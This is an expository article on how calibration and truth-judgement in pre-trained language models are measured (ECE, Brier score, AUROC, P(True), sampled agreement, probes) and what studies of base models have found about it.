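# Calibration about truth in pre-trained language models, and what factuality fine-tuning can make of it

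## What calibration means and how a model's confidence is read

A language model is a neural network that takes text and computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Calibration is agreement between confidence and frequency. For example, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days when she forecasts a 70% chance of rain. The central claim of a line of research from the early 2020s onwards is that pre-training, in which a model learns only to predict text, leaves the model with usable probabilities about what is true, and that later training can use those probabilities to make the model state fewer falsehoods.

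A language model directly assigns probabilities to tokens, not facts, so nobody can look up the probability it gives to the proposition that the United States bought Alaska in 1867. Researchers have to construct that number from the model's outputs or inner workings, and different methods may give different numbers. Defining what makes such a number good also takes care.

### The training stages

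Pre-training uses a very large collection of text. At each position, the model computes probabilities for the next token, and the training procedure applies a penalty of −log p, known as the log loss, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01, so confident misses are penalized heavily. The procedure adjusts the network's weights to lower the average penalty as it works through the collection. A base model has had only this training, and it continues documents. Given a trivia question, it may produce the answer or more trivia questions, since both follow trivia questions in ordinary text.

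Post-training is all the training that comes after pre-training. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same log loss as pre-training, but trains the model on prompts paired with exemplary responses written by people or other models. The model learns the format of a helpful assistant from these examples.

In preference training, a human or machine judge compares two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a separate reward model to these choices and then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs, making the preferred response more likely relative to a reference copy of the model.

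Reinforcement learning is the general method that RLHF uses. The model writes a complete response, a reward function scores it, and training raises the probability of responses that scored well. A program can compute the score without relying on human preferences, for example by comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one. Unlike the log loss, such a reward usually depends on which response the model produced, not on how much probability the model had placed on it. Factuality fine-tuning is any post-training meant to raise the share of a model's factual claims that are true, and it can use any of these methods.

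### Calibration and its error

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard definition for classifiers, and it carries over to language models. Let a model produce an answer together with a confidence. The model is perfectly calibrated if

P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

If a model is calibrated, we expect 80 of 100 answers given with confidence 0.8 to be correct. Calibration therefore applies to a set of answers, not to a single one. One wrong answer given with confidence 0.8 does not show that the model is miscalibrated, since detecting miscalibration requires many such answers.

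Calibration also depends on which questions are grouped together. Suppose a model assigns 70% confidence to each of 100 answers, half about history and half about chemistry, and gets 45 of the history answers and 25 of the chemistry answers right. It is perfectly calibrated over the whole set. But it is underconfident by 20 percentage points on history, where 90% of its answers are right, and overconfident by 20 points on chemistry, where 50% are right. A claim that a model is calibrated is therefore incomplete without the set of questions it applies to.

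The usual picture is a reliability diagram, which plots accuracy against confidence. Perfect calibration is the diagonal, and points below the diagonal mean overconfidence. The usual single number is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, sort the N predictions into bins of similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin b by the number of predictions n_b in it:

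ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|, summed over the bins.

Suppose 100 answers fall into two bins. The first holds 40 answers with an average confidence of 0.90, of which 30 are correct, so accuracy is 0.75 and the gap is 0.15. The second holds 60 answers with an average confidence of 0.60, of which 36 are correct, so there is no gap. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.06. Confidence is off by six percentage points on average, but all of the error comes from the first bin.

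ECE depends on how the bins are drawn. Guo and colleagues divide the confidence scale into intervals of equal width. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) puts an equal number of predictions into each of ten bins, and for multiple-choice questions its ECE counts only the option with the highest probability. Errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin. For example, in a bin from 0.5 to 0.6, half the answers might have a confidence of 0.51 and all be wrong, while the other half have a confidence of 0.59 and are all right. Average confidence is then 0.55 and accuracy is 0.50, so the bin contributes a gap of only 0.05, although the gaps for the two halves are 0.51 and 0.41. Two ECE figures are therefore comparable only if the questions and the binning match, and they often don't match across papers.

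### Proper scoring rules

A different approach grades every forecast individually and then averages the grades. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed the best-known grade of this kind while at the US Weather Bureau. In its present form, for a forecast p_i and an outcome y_i that is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not,

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p_i − y_i)², summed over the N forecasts.

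A lower Brier score is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. The score runs from 0 to 1. Brier's original version also added the squared error in the probability given to the event not happening, so his scores for rain or no rain are twice as large.

Brier's worry was that forecasters would play the system. Under a badly chosen scheme, a forecaster gets a better grade by announcing something other than what he expects. The modern name for a scheme without this defect is a proper scoring rule. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define it as follows. Write S(P, Q) for the expected penalty on a forecast P when outcomes really follow the distribution Q. The rule S is proper if

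S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q,

and strictly proper if equality holds only when P = Q. In words, no forecast has a lower expected penalty than the true probabilities, and under a strictly proper rule every other forecast has a higher one. (Some authors, Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, among them, turn the sign round so that high scores are good.)

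For the Brier score the proof takes one line. If the event has true probability q and the forecaster announces p, the expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster can't affect the last term, and the first is zero only if p = q. If the penalty were instead the distance |p − y|, its expected value would be q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p. For q = 0.7, this equals 0.7 − 0.4p, which is lowest at p = 1. Someone who believes 70% would therefore do best by announcing 100%, and a model trained on this rule would learn to do the same.

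The log loss is also strictly proper, but it penalizes confident errors more heavily than the Brier score does. A forecast of 1% for something that then happens scores 0.98 under the Brier score, close to the maximum of 1, and 4.6 under the log loss, which has no maximum. Because pre-training minimizes the log loss, it rewards honest probabilities for the next token, though getting from those to honest probabilities for facts is a further, nontrivial step.

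### Why calibration is not knowledge

Forecasts can be perfectly calibrated and still contain no information about any particular statement. Suppose half of 100 statements are true, and a forecaster who hasn't read them gives each a 50% chance of being true. All her forecasts fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.5, so her expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.

She lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher confidence to true statements than to false ones. The standard measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. To draw the curve, one accepts every statement whose confidence exceeds a threshold, then plots the share of true statements accepted against the share of false statements accepted as the threshold moves from top to bottom. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement has a higher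 confidence than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Perfect ranking gives 1 and chance gives 0.5. Our forecaster gives every statement the same confidence, so every comparison is a tie and her AUROC is 0.5. Her Brier score is 0.25, because every forecast misses by exactly a half.

Here she is beside two colleagues who judge the same 100 statements.

| Forecasts | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
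|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for every statement | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 80% for 50 statements, of which 40 are true; 20% for the other 50, of which 10 are true | 0 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 90% for every true statement, 80% for every false one | 0.45 | 1 | 0.325 |

The forecaster in the bottom row separates true from false without a mistake, yet has a worse Brier score than the constant forecaster, who read nothing. Waghmare and Ziegel describe a decomposition, long used by meteorologists, that explains why. The average score under a proper rule equals miscalibration, minus discrimination, plus the uncertainty of the outcomes. (Discrimination here measures how far the observed frequencies behind different forecasts spread out from the average; it is related to the AUROC but is not the same number.) Half the statements are true, so uncertainty is 0.25 for every forecaster. The constant forecaster scores 0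 − 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. The forecaster with the 80s and 20s scores 0 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.16. The one with the 90s and 80s scores 0.325 − 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.325, because her discrimination is the highest possible but the numbers she chose make her miscalibration even larger.

Her forecasts are easy to fix, because they become perfect if each 90% is read as 100% and each 80% as 0%. Statistical recalibration does this kind of relabelling. For instance, Platt scaling, which Guo and colleagues review, converts a classifier's raw score z into σ(az + b), where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1 and the experimenter fits a and b on questions with known answers. Relabelling that preserves the order of the forecasts doesn't change the AUROC, so there is no comparable fix for the constant forecaster, whose forecasts are all the same.

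Brier made much the same point about rain forecasts. He wrote that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies does not establish that forecasts are useful, because one also has to know how often the forecaster gives probabilities near 0% or 100%. Similarly, a low ECE alone is weak evidence that a language model has latent knowledge, meaning information about what is true that can be extracted from the model whether or not its answers show it. A high AUROC is better evidence. Calibration becomes useful once the model's confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, because one can then act directly on the number, for instance by withholding every answer below 60%.

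### Confidence from answer options

All these metrics require a confidence value, which an evaluator must first obtain from the language model. The example below uses the question "In what year did the United States buy Alaska from Russia?", whose correct answer is 1867. All other numbers in the example are invented.

The obvious way to measure a model's confidence in an answer is to multiply the probabilities of its tokens, but the result also depends on wording. A model might give 0.41 to "1867", 0.22 to "In 1867", and the rest to full sentences and other years. The 0.41 then reflects both doubt about the year and uncertainty about how to phrase it. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026) add in *Truth in Contrast* that a text's likelihood also depends on how common its words are and what form the sentence takes. A true statement in rare words can easily be less probable than a false one in common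 words.

Lettered options give each answer a single wording, its letter. The prompt contains the question and a list, say (A) 1853, (B) 1867, (C) 1912 and (D) 1959, and ends with "Answer:". The experimenter reads the probability of each letter as the next token. Suppose these are 0.09 for A, 0.76 for B, 0.02 for C and 0.08 for D, with the remaining 0.05 spread over other tokens. Dividing B's 0.76 by the four letters' total of 0.95 gives a confidence of 0.80 in B.

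The 0.80 depends on which four options are listed. Replacing 1912 with 1868 may well lower the figure for B, and making the other options absurd years will push it towards 1, though what the model has learned about Alaska stays the same. A tendency to favour a particular letter or position in the list also affects the figure, and shuffling the options can reveal this. Kadavath and colleagues tried a stricter version that replaces the last option with "none of the above". Comparing the listed years is then not enough, because the right one may be missing.

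In P(True), the model judges a proposed answer instead of choosing among rival options. The model first answers the question freely, and the experimenter then puts that answer into a second prompt. In the format of Kadavath and colleagues, this prompt repeats the question, gives the line "Proposed Answer: 1867", and asks "Is the proposed answer:" above two choices, "(A) True" and "(B) False". It ends with "The proposed answer is:", and the confidence is the probability that the next token is the letter for "True". If A gets 0.72 and B gets 0.24, researchers can report 0.72 or, after dividing by the total for the two letters, 0.75. They call the prompt few-shot if it opens with several worked examples and zero-shot if it has none. The prompt may also list other answers the model gave to the same question, so that it sees, say, 1868 and 1853 when it judges 1867.

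Because each proposed answer gets its own prompt, the model's probabilities can be incoherent. The same model could give 0.75 to 1867 and 0.40 to 1868, which sum to more than 1. P(True) also depends on how the model handles an artificial question format. A base model that has seen no examples of the format may put close to 50% on each letter whatever the answer, and a model biased towards "True" will look confident about everything. Either result looks like a belief about Alaska but is an effect of the prompt. As Kadavath and colleagues point out, a model also ordinarily has no marker of which text it wrote, so it is unclear whether P(True) measures confidence in the model's own answer or in someone else's.

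### Confidence from repeated samples

A third procedure, which needs no special prompts, is to ask the model the same question many times and count how often it gives the same answer. This works because a model normally draws each token at random according to its probabilities, so repeated runs can differ.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) measures a model's confidence by sampling many responses to the same question and grouping them into classes by meaning. To group them, a second language model reduces each response to a short standard answer. The largest class is the original model's answer, and its share of the samples is the confidence. The probability of a class is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts in it, and the class's share of the samples estimates that sum.

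Suppose that 100 sampled answers to the Alaska question include "1867" 41 times, "In 1867" 22 times, and longer sentences giving 1867 another 13 times. Ten samples say 1868, eight say 1853 and six say 1959. Grouped by meaning, the largest class has 76 members, so sampled agreement is 0.76. Grouped by exact spelling, the largest class has only 41 members and the confidence drops to 0.41, which brings back the wording problem the method was supposed to solve. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) also draws 100 samples per question but groups them by matching strings. This is a reasonable shortcut when answers are names or dates, but a poor one when they are sentences.

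The grouping can also be too coarse. Russia and the United States signed the Alaska treaty in March 1867, and the territory changed hands in October. Whether "March 1867" and "October 1867" belong in the same group depends on the question.

Ambiguous questions distort confidence most when it is measured by agreement among repeated answers. A model asked "When did Alaska become American?" might answer 1867 half of the time and 1959, the year of statehood, the other half. Agreement falls to 0.5 although the model may have learned both dates. Questions with many correct answers have the same effect on a larger scale. When asked to name a river in Alaska, a model that draws on a dozen real ones looks less certain than a model that has only encountered the Yukon. Wei and colleagues guard against this by requiring each question to have a single indisputable answer, so they ask "which city" instead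 of "where" and "what year" instead of "when".

Agreement between samples also depends on temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each draw. At temperature 1 the model samples from its probabilities unchanged. At temperature 0.5 the software squares them and rescales them to sum to 1, so a token choice of 0.76 against 0.24 becomes 0.91 against 0.09. Near zero the most probable token is chosen almost every time, and agreement approaches 1 on every question, even the hard ones. Both of these studies sample at temperature 1. The number of samples affects how precisely agreement can be measured. With 100 draws, the measured share falls within about four percentage points of a true share of 0.76 in two runs out of three. With four draws, the largest share can only be 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.

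Sampled agreement is distinctive because it measures only how often the model gives an answer. The figure of 0.76 is how often it produces a certain year, and nothing in the procedure refers to Alaska's actual history. Calling the model calibrated on this measure is therefore an empirical claim, which could have been false, that across many questions the model repeats its answers as often as it is right.

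### Confidence in the model's own words

The most direct method is to ask the model how confident it is. On the Alaska question, it writes "1867, 90%". Wei and colleagues prompt for a best guess and the percentage chance that the guess is correct. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, a 2026 paper, uses two versions, in which the model either gives a number from 0 to 100 straight away or reasons step by step first. The model can also use words such as "fairly sure", but then someone has to decide what percentage they stand for.

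This is stated confidence, and it requires only one run and no access to token probabilities. The drawback is that the model generates the 90% in the same way as the rest of the reply, and the figure need not have any connection with the 0.76 or the 0.80. People write some percentages far more often than others, and a model that imitates human writing can pick up the habit, so the 90% may reflect a bias toward round numbers. The scale in the prompt may also affect the figure, as may post-training, which can make a model sound more or less confident without changing what it gets right. When a reply contains several claims, it isn't always clear which of them the percentage refers to.

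Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, recover some of the information that a written confidence number leaves out by using the probabilities the model gave to each possible digit. Suppose that at the tens place the model gave 0.6 to the digit 9, 0.3 to 8 and 0.1 to 7, and at the units place 0.8 to 0 and 0.2 to 5. The tens contribute 54 + 24 + 7 = 85 and the units contribute 1, for a confidence of 86%. The method treats the two digits as independent, which is an approximation. Unlike reading the written number, it also requires token probabilities, which the companies that sell access to models do not always provide.

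### Classifiers on internal activations

The last method uses the model's activations instead of its output. Activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer computes for every token as the model processes text. Researchers train a classifier, called a probe, to find a pattern in them that is associated with truth. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this line of research to the work of Azaria and Mitchell and of Marks and Tegmark.

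To build a probe, an experimenter takes a few thousand statements or answers already known to be true or false, runs each through the model, and records the activations h at one layer, typically at the last token. The experimenter then fits a simple formula, usually σ(w·h + b), choosing the weights w and the constant b so that the output is near 1 for true items and near 0 for false ones, and tests it on items not used in the fitting. The probe might return 0.83 for "The United States bought Alaska in 1867" and 0.22 for the same sentence with 1853. A probe can also be applied before the model has given an answer. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) applies one partway through a model's written reasoning.

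Kadavath and colleagues train something similar to a probe, an extra output attached to the model that predicts from the question alone whether the model will answer correctly. They call the prediction P(IK), for "I know". To get training labels, they sample 30 answers to each question and grade them. If 23 of the 30 answers to the Alaska question were 1867, the question would appear in the training data 23 times labeled "I know" and 7 times labeled "I don't know", and the ideal prediction would be 0.77. This training adjusts the whole model, not just the added output, so P(IK) is a less pure measure of what the model learned in pre-training than a probe on a frozen model.

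Both methods bring in outside information, which can confound their results. The experimenter supplies the labels, and the classifier learns whatever separates the true statements from the false ones. If the true statements happen to be shorter, or to mention more famous places, a classifier can score well on length or fame. Testing it on a subject absent from the training data gives some protection. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with P(IK), where a classifier might learn how hard a question is for anybody rather than whether this particular model has the answer. They give an example from the researcher Owain Evans. If a model is asked to name a composite number (one with divisors other than 1 and itself) between 1 and 100 and picks blindly, it will be right about three times in four. Its P(IK) of 0.75 would reflect only how common composite numbers are.

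Probes also need metrics for both discrimination and calibration. According to *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), earlier researchers tended to validate probes for discrimination without examining calibration. An AUROC of 0.9 shows that a probe ranks statements well, but it does not establish that the probe's score of 0.83 for 1867 means an 83% chance of being correct.

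## Evidence that pre-trained models can judge truth

Two early studies found that language models were poorly calibrated. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2021) tested question-answering models, and *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) tested OpenAI's GPT-3 on MMLU, the paper's set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic summarized earlier work, writing that researchers typically had to adjust a model's probabilities to get good calibration.

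Calibration improved with model size on BIG-Bench, a large collaborative collection of tests. Gopher's developers at DeepMind had also looked briefly at its calibration on MMLU and found promising results, which led Kadavath and colleagues to try different layouts for multiple-choice questions.

### Choosing among lettered options

Kadavath and colleagues tested four base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters, each pre-trained on 850 billion tokens. Their questions came from MMLU, all the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-Bench, LogiQA (logic problems), QuALITY (questions about long passages) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). When the prompt listed the options with letters, the largest models were well calibrated on all of these, including LogiQA, which was hard for the models. Across the BIG-Bench tasks, a model's accuracy had no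 noticeable correlation with its calibration.

Calibration depended heavily on the layout of the questions. It was worse in BIG-Bench's default format, which lists the options without letters and requires the model to write out its choice in full. Including five worked examples in the prompt improved calibration.

The models' accuracy fell sharply and their calibration became much worse on the stricter version, which had "none of the above" as the last option. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely, and 20 worked examples didn't help.

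This could mean that the model can't judge an answer on its own, or only that it is biased against the phrase "none of the above". A second experiment supports the second explanation. For each question, the model judged the correct answer and one random incorrect answer separately as true or false. The largest model was well calibrated on BIG-Bench here too, except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident. So it could judge single answers, at least when the incorrect ones were picked at random, and many of those may have been easy to reject.

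### Judging its own answers

A model's own mistakes should be harder to catch than random wrong options, because the model found them plausible enough to write. Kadavath and colleagues had their models answer trivia questions (TriviaQA), fill in missing words in stories (LAMBADA), do arithmetic, solve school maths problems (GSM8k) and write short programs (HumanEval). They then measured P(True) for these answers.

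Without worked examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically close to 50%, but the largest model's values were noticeably higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones. Adding 20 worked examples mainly improved calibration and raised the AUROC much less. The model could therefore largely distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones without the examples, which mostly helped it express that distinction as calibrated probabilities.

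Showing the model five of its own answers to the same question before asking whether one of them was true also helped. This is somewhat like sampled agreement, except that the model sees the other answers itself and nobody counts them. The gain was large for short answers and smaller for programs and worked solutions. With these methods, answers that the largest model gave a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be correct than its answers in general, and this advantage grew with model size.

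Some of the models' calibration in these experiments is weak evidence that they can judge truth, though. The smaller models got almost every program and mathematics problem wrong, so they could be well calibrated by giving a low probability to every answer. Models also judged answers written by models of other sizes, and answers from smaller models were always easier to judge. As models improve, then, their remaining mistakes become harder to detect, so the judge has to improve as well, which it did in these experiments.

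### Predicting success from the question alone

P(IK), the trained prediction of whether the model will answer a question correctly, did very well on the kind of question it was trained on, but its results on new kinds were mixed. The table gives Kadavath and colleagues' figures for the 52-billion-parameter model. One version of P(IK) was trained only on TriviaQA, and the other on the datasets in the first four rows. Neither was trained on GSM8k.

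| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python programs | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8k | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

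On LAMBADA, the trivia-trained predictor had a Brier score of 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always predicting 50%. It gave low probabilities to nearly all the passages, including the many that the model could complete. On arithmetic, it could tell easy sums from hard ones, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated. Its AUROC was 0.928, higher than on trivia, and its Brier score was 0.194, compared with 0.042 when the training data included arithmetic.

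P(IK) also changed with information in the prompt, although the predictor was trained only on bare questions. It was 18% for the question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?" and rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question. Hints for mathematics problems also raised P(IK). Even hints that led to a wrong answer raised it somewhat, though less than good hints did.

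### Agreement among repeated answers

All of this evidence comes from one company's models, and much of it depends on an artificial question format. In November 2025, Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple avoided both limitations by measuring sampled agreement in models from several developers, including the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. For each question, they put five worked examples in the prompt and drew 50 answers at temperature 1.

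The questions came from four datasets: TriviaQA, GSM8k, OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level mathematics problems), and SimpleQA (short factual questions that Wei and colleagues selected to be hard for OpenAI's models). The more than 650 evaluations included post-trained models and models that reasoned step by step before answering, many of which were miscalibrated. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated. Whether they answered in a phrase or a full sentence made little difference, and even models with fewer than a billion parameters did well.

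The SimpleQA result is perhaps the most impressive. A small model gets few of these questions right, so it can only be calibrated if its 50 answers to a question are spread over many different names and dates. A model that had only learned to imitate a confident quiz contestant might have given the same wrong name 40 times. Nakkiran and colleagues also propose an explanation for this spread, which depends on whether a model can predict its answer before it starts writing.

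Their main measure was calibration error, which by itself is a poor guide to how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) measured this separation in three open base models (Olmo 3 7B, Olmo 3 32B and Marin 8B) on questions from TriviaQA and the quiz show Jeopardy. They searched for ten highly probable answers to each question rather than sampling, grouped those with the same meaning, and added up the probabilities within each group. The resulting confidence scores had an AUROC between 0.87 and 0.90.

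Neither result covers stated confidence. Wang and colleagues left it out because their early experiments with it went badly, which they attributed to base models not having learned to follow instructions.

### Statements without a question

Srey and colleagues got less encouraging results in October 2026. They used about 6,000 short statements, roughly half of them true, on six topics such as cities and chemical elements. Each appeared in eight languages, making 48,680 in total. In English, P(True) had an ECE of about 0.35 and an AUROC of about 0.62, not much better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

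However, most of the runs behind these averages used post-trained models. Srey and colleagues tested 12 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen-3, Qwen-3.5 and Gemma-4 families, each in a base version and an instruction-tuned version. Their main figures average over three settings, and only one of the three uses the base versions. Over all eight languages, P(True) has an ECE of 0.34 in the three settings together and 0.20 for the base models alone. The base models' results, again over all languages, look like this:

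| Confidence measure, base models only | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True), probability of the letter for "True" | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| P(True), divided by the total for both letters | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.24 |
| Likelihood contrast | 0.14 | 0.74 | 0.24 |

The first two rows differ only by a division, which raises the AUROC from 0.65 to 0.78. The models evidently gave a good deal of probability to tokens other than the two letters, and the amount varied between statements. This is a problem with the format, not with what the models had learned about cities. Srey and colleagues' prompt also contained no worked examples, and Kadavath and colleagues had likewise found P(True) badly calibrated without them. So the two studies disagree less than one would think from their headline figures.

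The likelihood contrast in the last row is Srey and colleagues' own method. It avoids asking the model anything. One computes the probability of the statement y twice, once after a phrase such as "The following statement is factually true:" and once after the same phrase with "false". With L for the number of tokens in the statement, the confidence is

σ( [log P(y | "true" phrase) − log P(y | "false" phrase)] / L ),

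where the difference in brackets is averaged over five wordings of the phrases. Rare words make a statement improbable after either phrase, so their effect largely cancels, which deals with a major defect of raw text probabilities. In English, over all three settings, the contrast had an ECE of about 0.16 and an AUROC of about 0.78, much better than plain P(True).

Still, a Brier score of 0.24 is barely better than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Dividing by L is probably part of the reason, because it pulls the confidences towards 50%. Suppose a 12-token statement is 20 times as probable after the "true" phrase as after the "false" one. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, a twelfth of that is 0.25, and σ(0.25) is 0.56. Without the division, the confidence would be 0.95. The method also assumes that half of the statements are true. When Srey and colleagues made the mix very uneven,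 the ECE rose to about 0.4, and correcting for the known share of true statements brought it down to as little as 0.04.

The comparison between languages shows why ECE can't be read alone. The contrast's ECE was 0.16 in English and only 0.06 in Hindi and Thai, but its AUROC was 0.78 in English, 0.58 in Hindi and 0.60 in Thai. In Hindi and Thai, the models could hardly tell true statements from false ones and gave nearly all of them a confidence around 50%, which was well calibrated only because half the statements were true. The statements were translations of the same set, so whatever the models had learned about the facts was far easier to elicit in English.

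### Consistency between statements

Calibration concerns averages over many answers, so a calibrated model could still give high probabilities to some pairs of contradictory claims, such as that Paris is in France and that it is in Germany. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson et al., 2026) checked for such contradictions in 12 base models from the Gemma-3, Llama-3 and Qwen3 families, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters.

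They looked at the probability of a single next token, for example "dog" after "A Golden Retriever is a". Many words could follow, so even a perfectly good one may have a low probability. To correct for this, they multiplied the token's odds by an estimate of how many plausible continuations there were, and took the result as the probability that the token is an acceptable continuation. Then they applied logical rules. The rule for negation is that "dog" should be acceptable after exactly one of "A Golden Retriever is a" and "A Golden Retriever is not a". If the two probabilities are p and q, and we treat them as independent, the rule holds with probability

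p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).

For instance, this is 0.26 when p = 0.9 and q = 0.8. That is worse than chance, since a model that gave 0.5 to both would get 0.5.

The models beat chance on the negation rule in only 16% to 23% of the examples. On the rule that a place can't be in two countries, they beat chance in 9% to 32%. These poor results count against the idea that pre-training gives a model a consistent set of beliefs that can be inferred directly from its next-token probabilities.

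It would be misleading to treat them as evidence that the models can't judge truth, however.

 

A continuation can be acceptable without making a true statement. "Dog" is a reasonable next word after both "A Golden Retriever is a" and "A Golden Retriever is not a", because the second sentence could end "dog for a small flat". Nobody asked these models whether the statements were true. Applying the same rules to P(True), the probability a model assigns to "True" when asked whether a statement is true, would show how much of the inconsistency comes from using next-word probabilities as the measure.

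### Model size

Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration improved with model size in almost all cases. Nakkiran and colleagues found no such trend in base models that answered directly. They used accuracy as a stand-in for scale, because developers often don't publish how they trained their models, and found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error.

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) help to explain the difference in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*. They measured the ECE of Pythia, a family of eight open base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same order. When predicting the next token of ordinary text, every model had an ECE below 0.1, and size had little effect. When predicting the first token of a name or other entity in a Wikipedia passage, larger models were more accurate and better calibrated.

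On MMLU, the ECE fell steadily with size, although all the models were only slightly better than chance. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the larger models were more aware of their own limits. But the larger models' confidence was also lower and less spread out, which could explain the trend without such awareness. A model that guesses among four options is calibrated if it gives each about 25%, even if its confidence doesn't separate the questions it can answer from those it can't. The trend with size also held in two other families of base models, Llama 2 and OPT, but the original Llama models had outliers.

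*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) reports how much the log loss of public models falls after a fitted correction to their next-token probabilities. For Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, the loss fell by between 0.0004% and 0.044%, and it fell most for the largest model. A better correction might reduce the loss further, so these figures are only a lower limit on the miscalibration, but they give no sign that small models are worse calibrated.

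Most of these results would be explained if size mainly helps a model cope with the form of the question. Continuing a text and answering a question directly are close to what a base model does in pre-training, and even small models are calibrated on these tasks. Lettered options and P(True) require the model to turn what it has learned into a choice between letters, which larger models do better. Zhu and colleagues' Wikipedia task fits this explanation less well, since it uses ordinary text and size still helped. A possible reason is that names are a small part of all text, so a model can be calibrated on text overall while being miscalibrated on names.

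Discrimination is more clearly related to model size, with some exceptions. In Srey and colleagues' tests, the likelihood contrast's AUROC generally rose with size in both Qwen families, but a 4-billion-parameter Gemma-4 model had a higher AUROC than the 12-billion one. These results combine base and tuned versions.

Logical consistency sometimes got worse as models got larger. Richardson and colleagues tested rules such as "if a golden retriever is a dog, it is also a mammal". The smallest Gemma-3 model beat chance on rules of this kind in 80% of examples, and the largest in 45%. The Llama and Qwen models showed the same decline. The larger models tended to give the specific word "dog" a higher probability than the general word "mammal", whereas logic requires "mammal" to be at least as probable. People usually call a golden retriever a dog, so the larger models may just be better at predicting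 what people write. Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models reason worse.

### Checkpoints during pre-training

Some developers release checkpoints, copies of a model saved at intervals during training, which let researchers see when calibration appears. Zhu and colleagues examined checkpoints of the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and found that its calibration error on ordinary text dropped very early, then stayed low while accuracy kept rising. A model can therefore be calibrated long before it has learned most of what it will learn, as long as it is unsure about what it hasn't learned yet.

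The model took longer to learn facts. After 256 and 512 training steps, it got almost none of the Wikipedia entities right at any level of confidence, but both accuracy and calibration improved after that. On MMLU, the calibration error kept falling until the last checkpoint, at 143,000 steps, where it rose. Zhu and colleagues mention overfitting as a possible cause but had no later checkpoints to test this.

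A model's ability to separate true from false grows throughout pre-training. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports the error of a truth probe, trained on a million labels, at successive checkpoints of Olmo 3. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the error was 0.286 after 10,000 steps, 0.151 at the end of the first stage of pre-training and 0.111 in the released base model. For the 32-billion-parameter model, it fell from 0.177 after 15,000 steps to 0.072. These errors measure how well the probe discriminates between true and false, not whether its scores were calibrated.

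### Self-knowledge or question difficulty

A model could score well on many of these tests just by recognizing which questions are hard for everybody. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two 12-billion-parameter models that had the same design but different pre-training data. They selected the trivia questions that only one of the two answered correctly, 650 for model A and 826 for model B. Model A's average P(IK), its predicted probability of knowing the answer, was 0.463 on its own questions and 0.408 on B's. Model B's average was 0.477 on its own questions and 0.409 on A's. Each model's predictions thus reflected some information about that model in particular, but the gap of about six percentage points is small.

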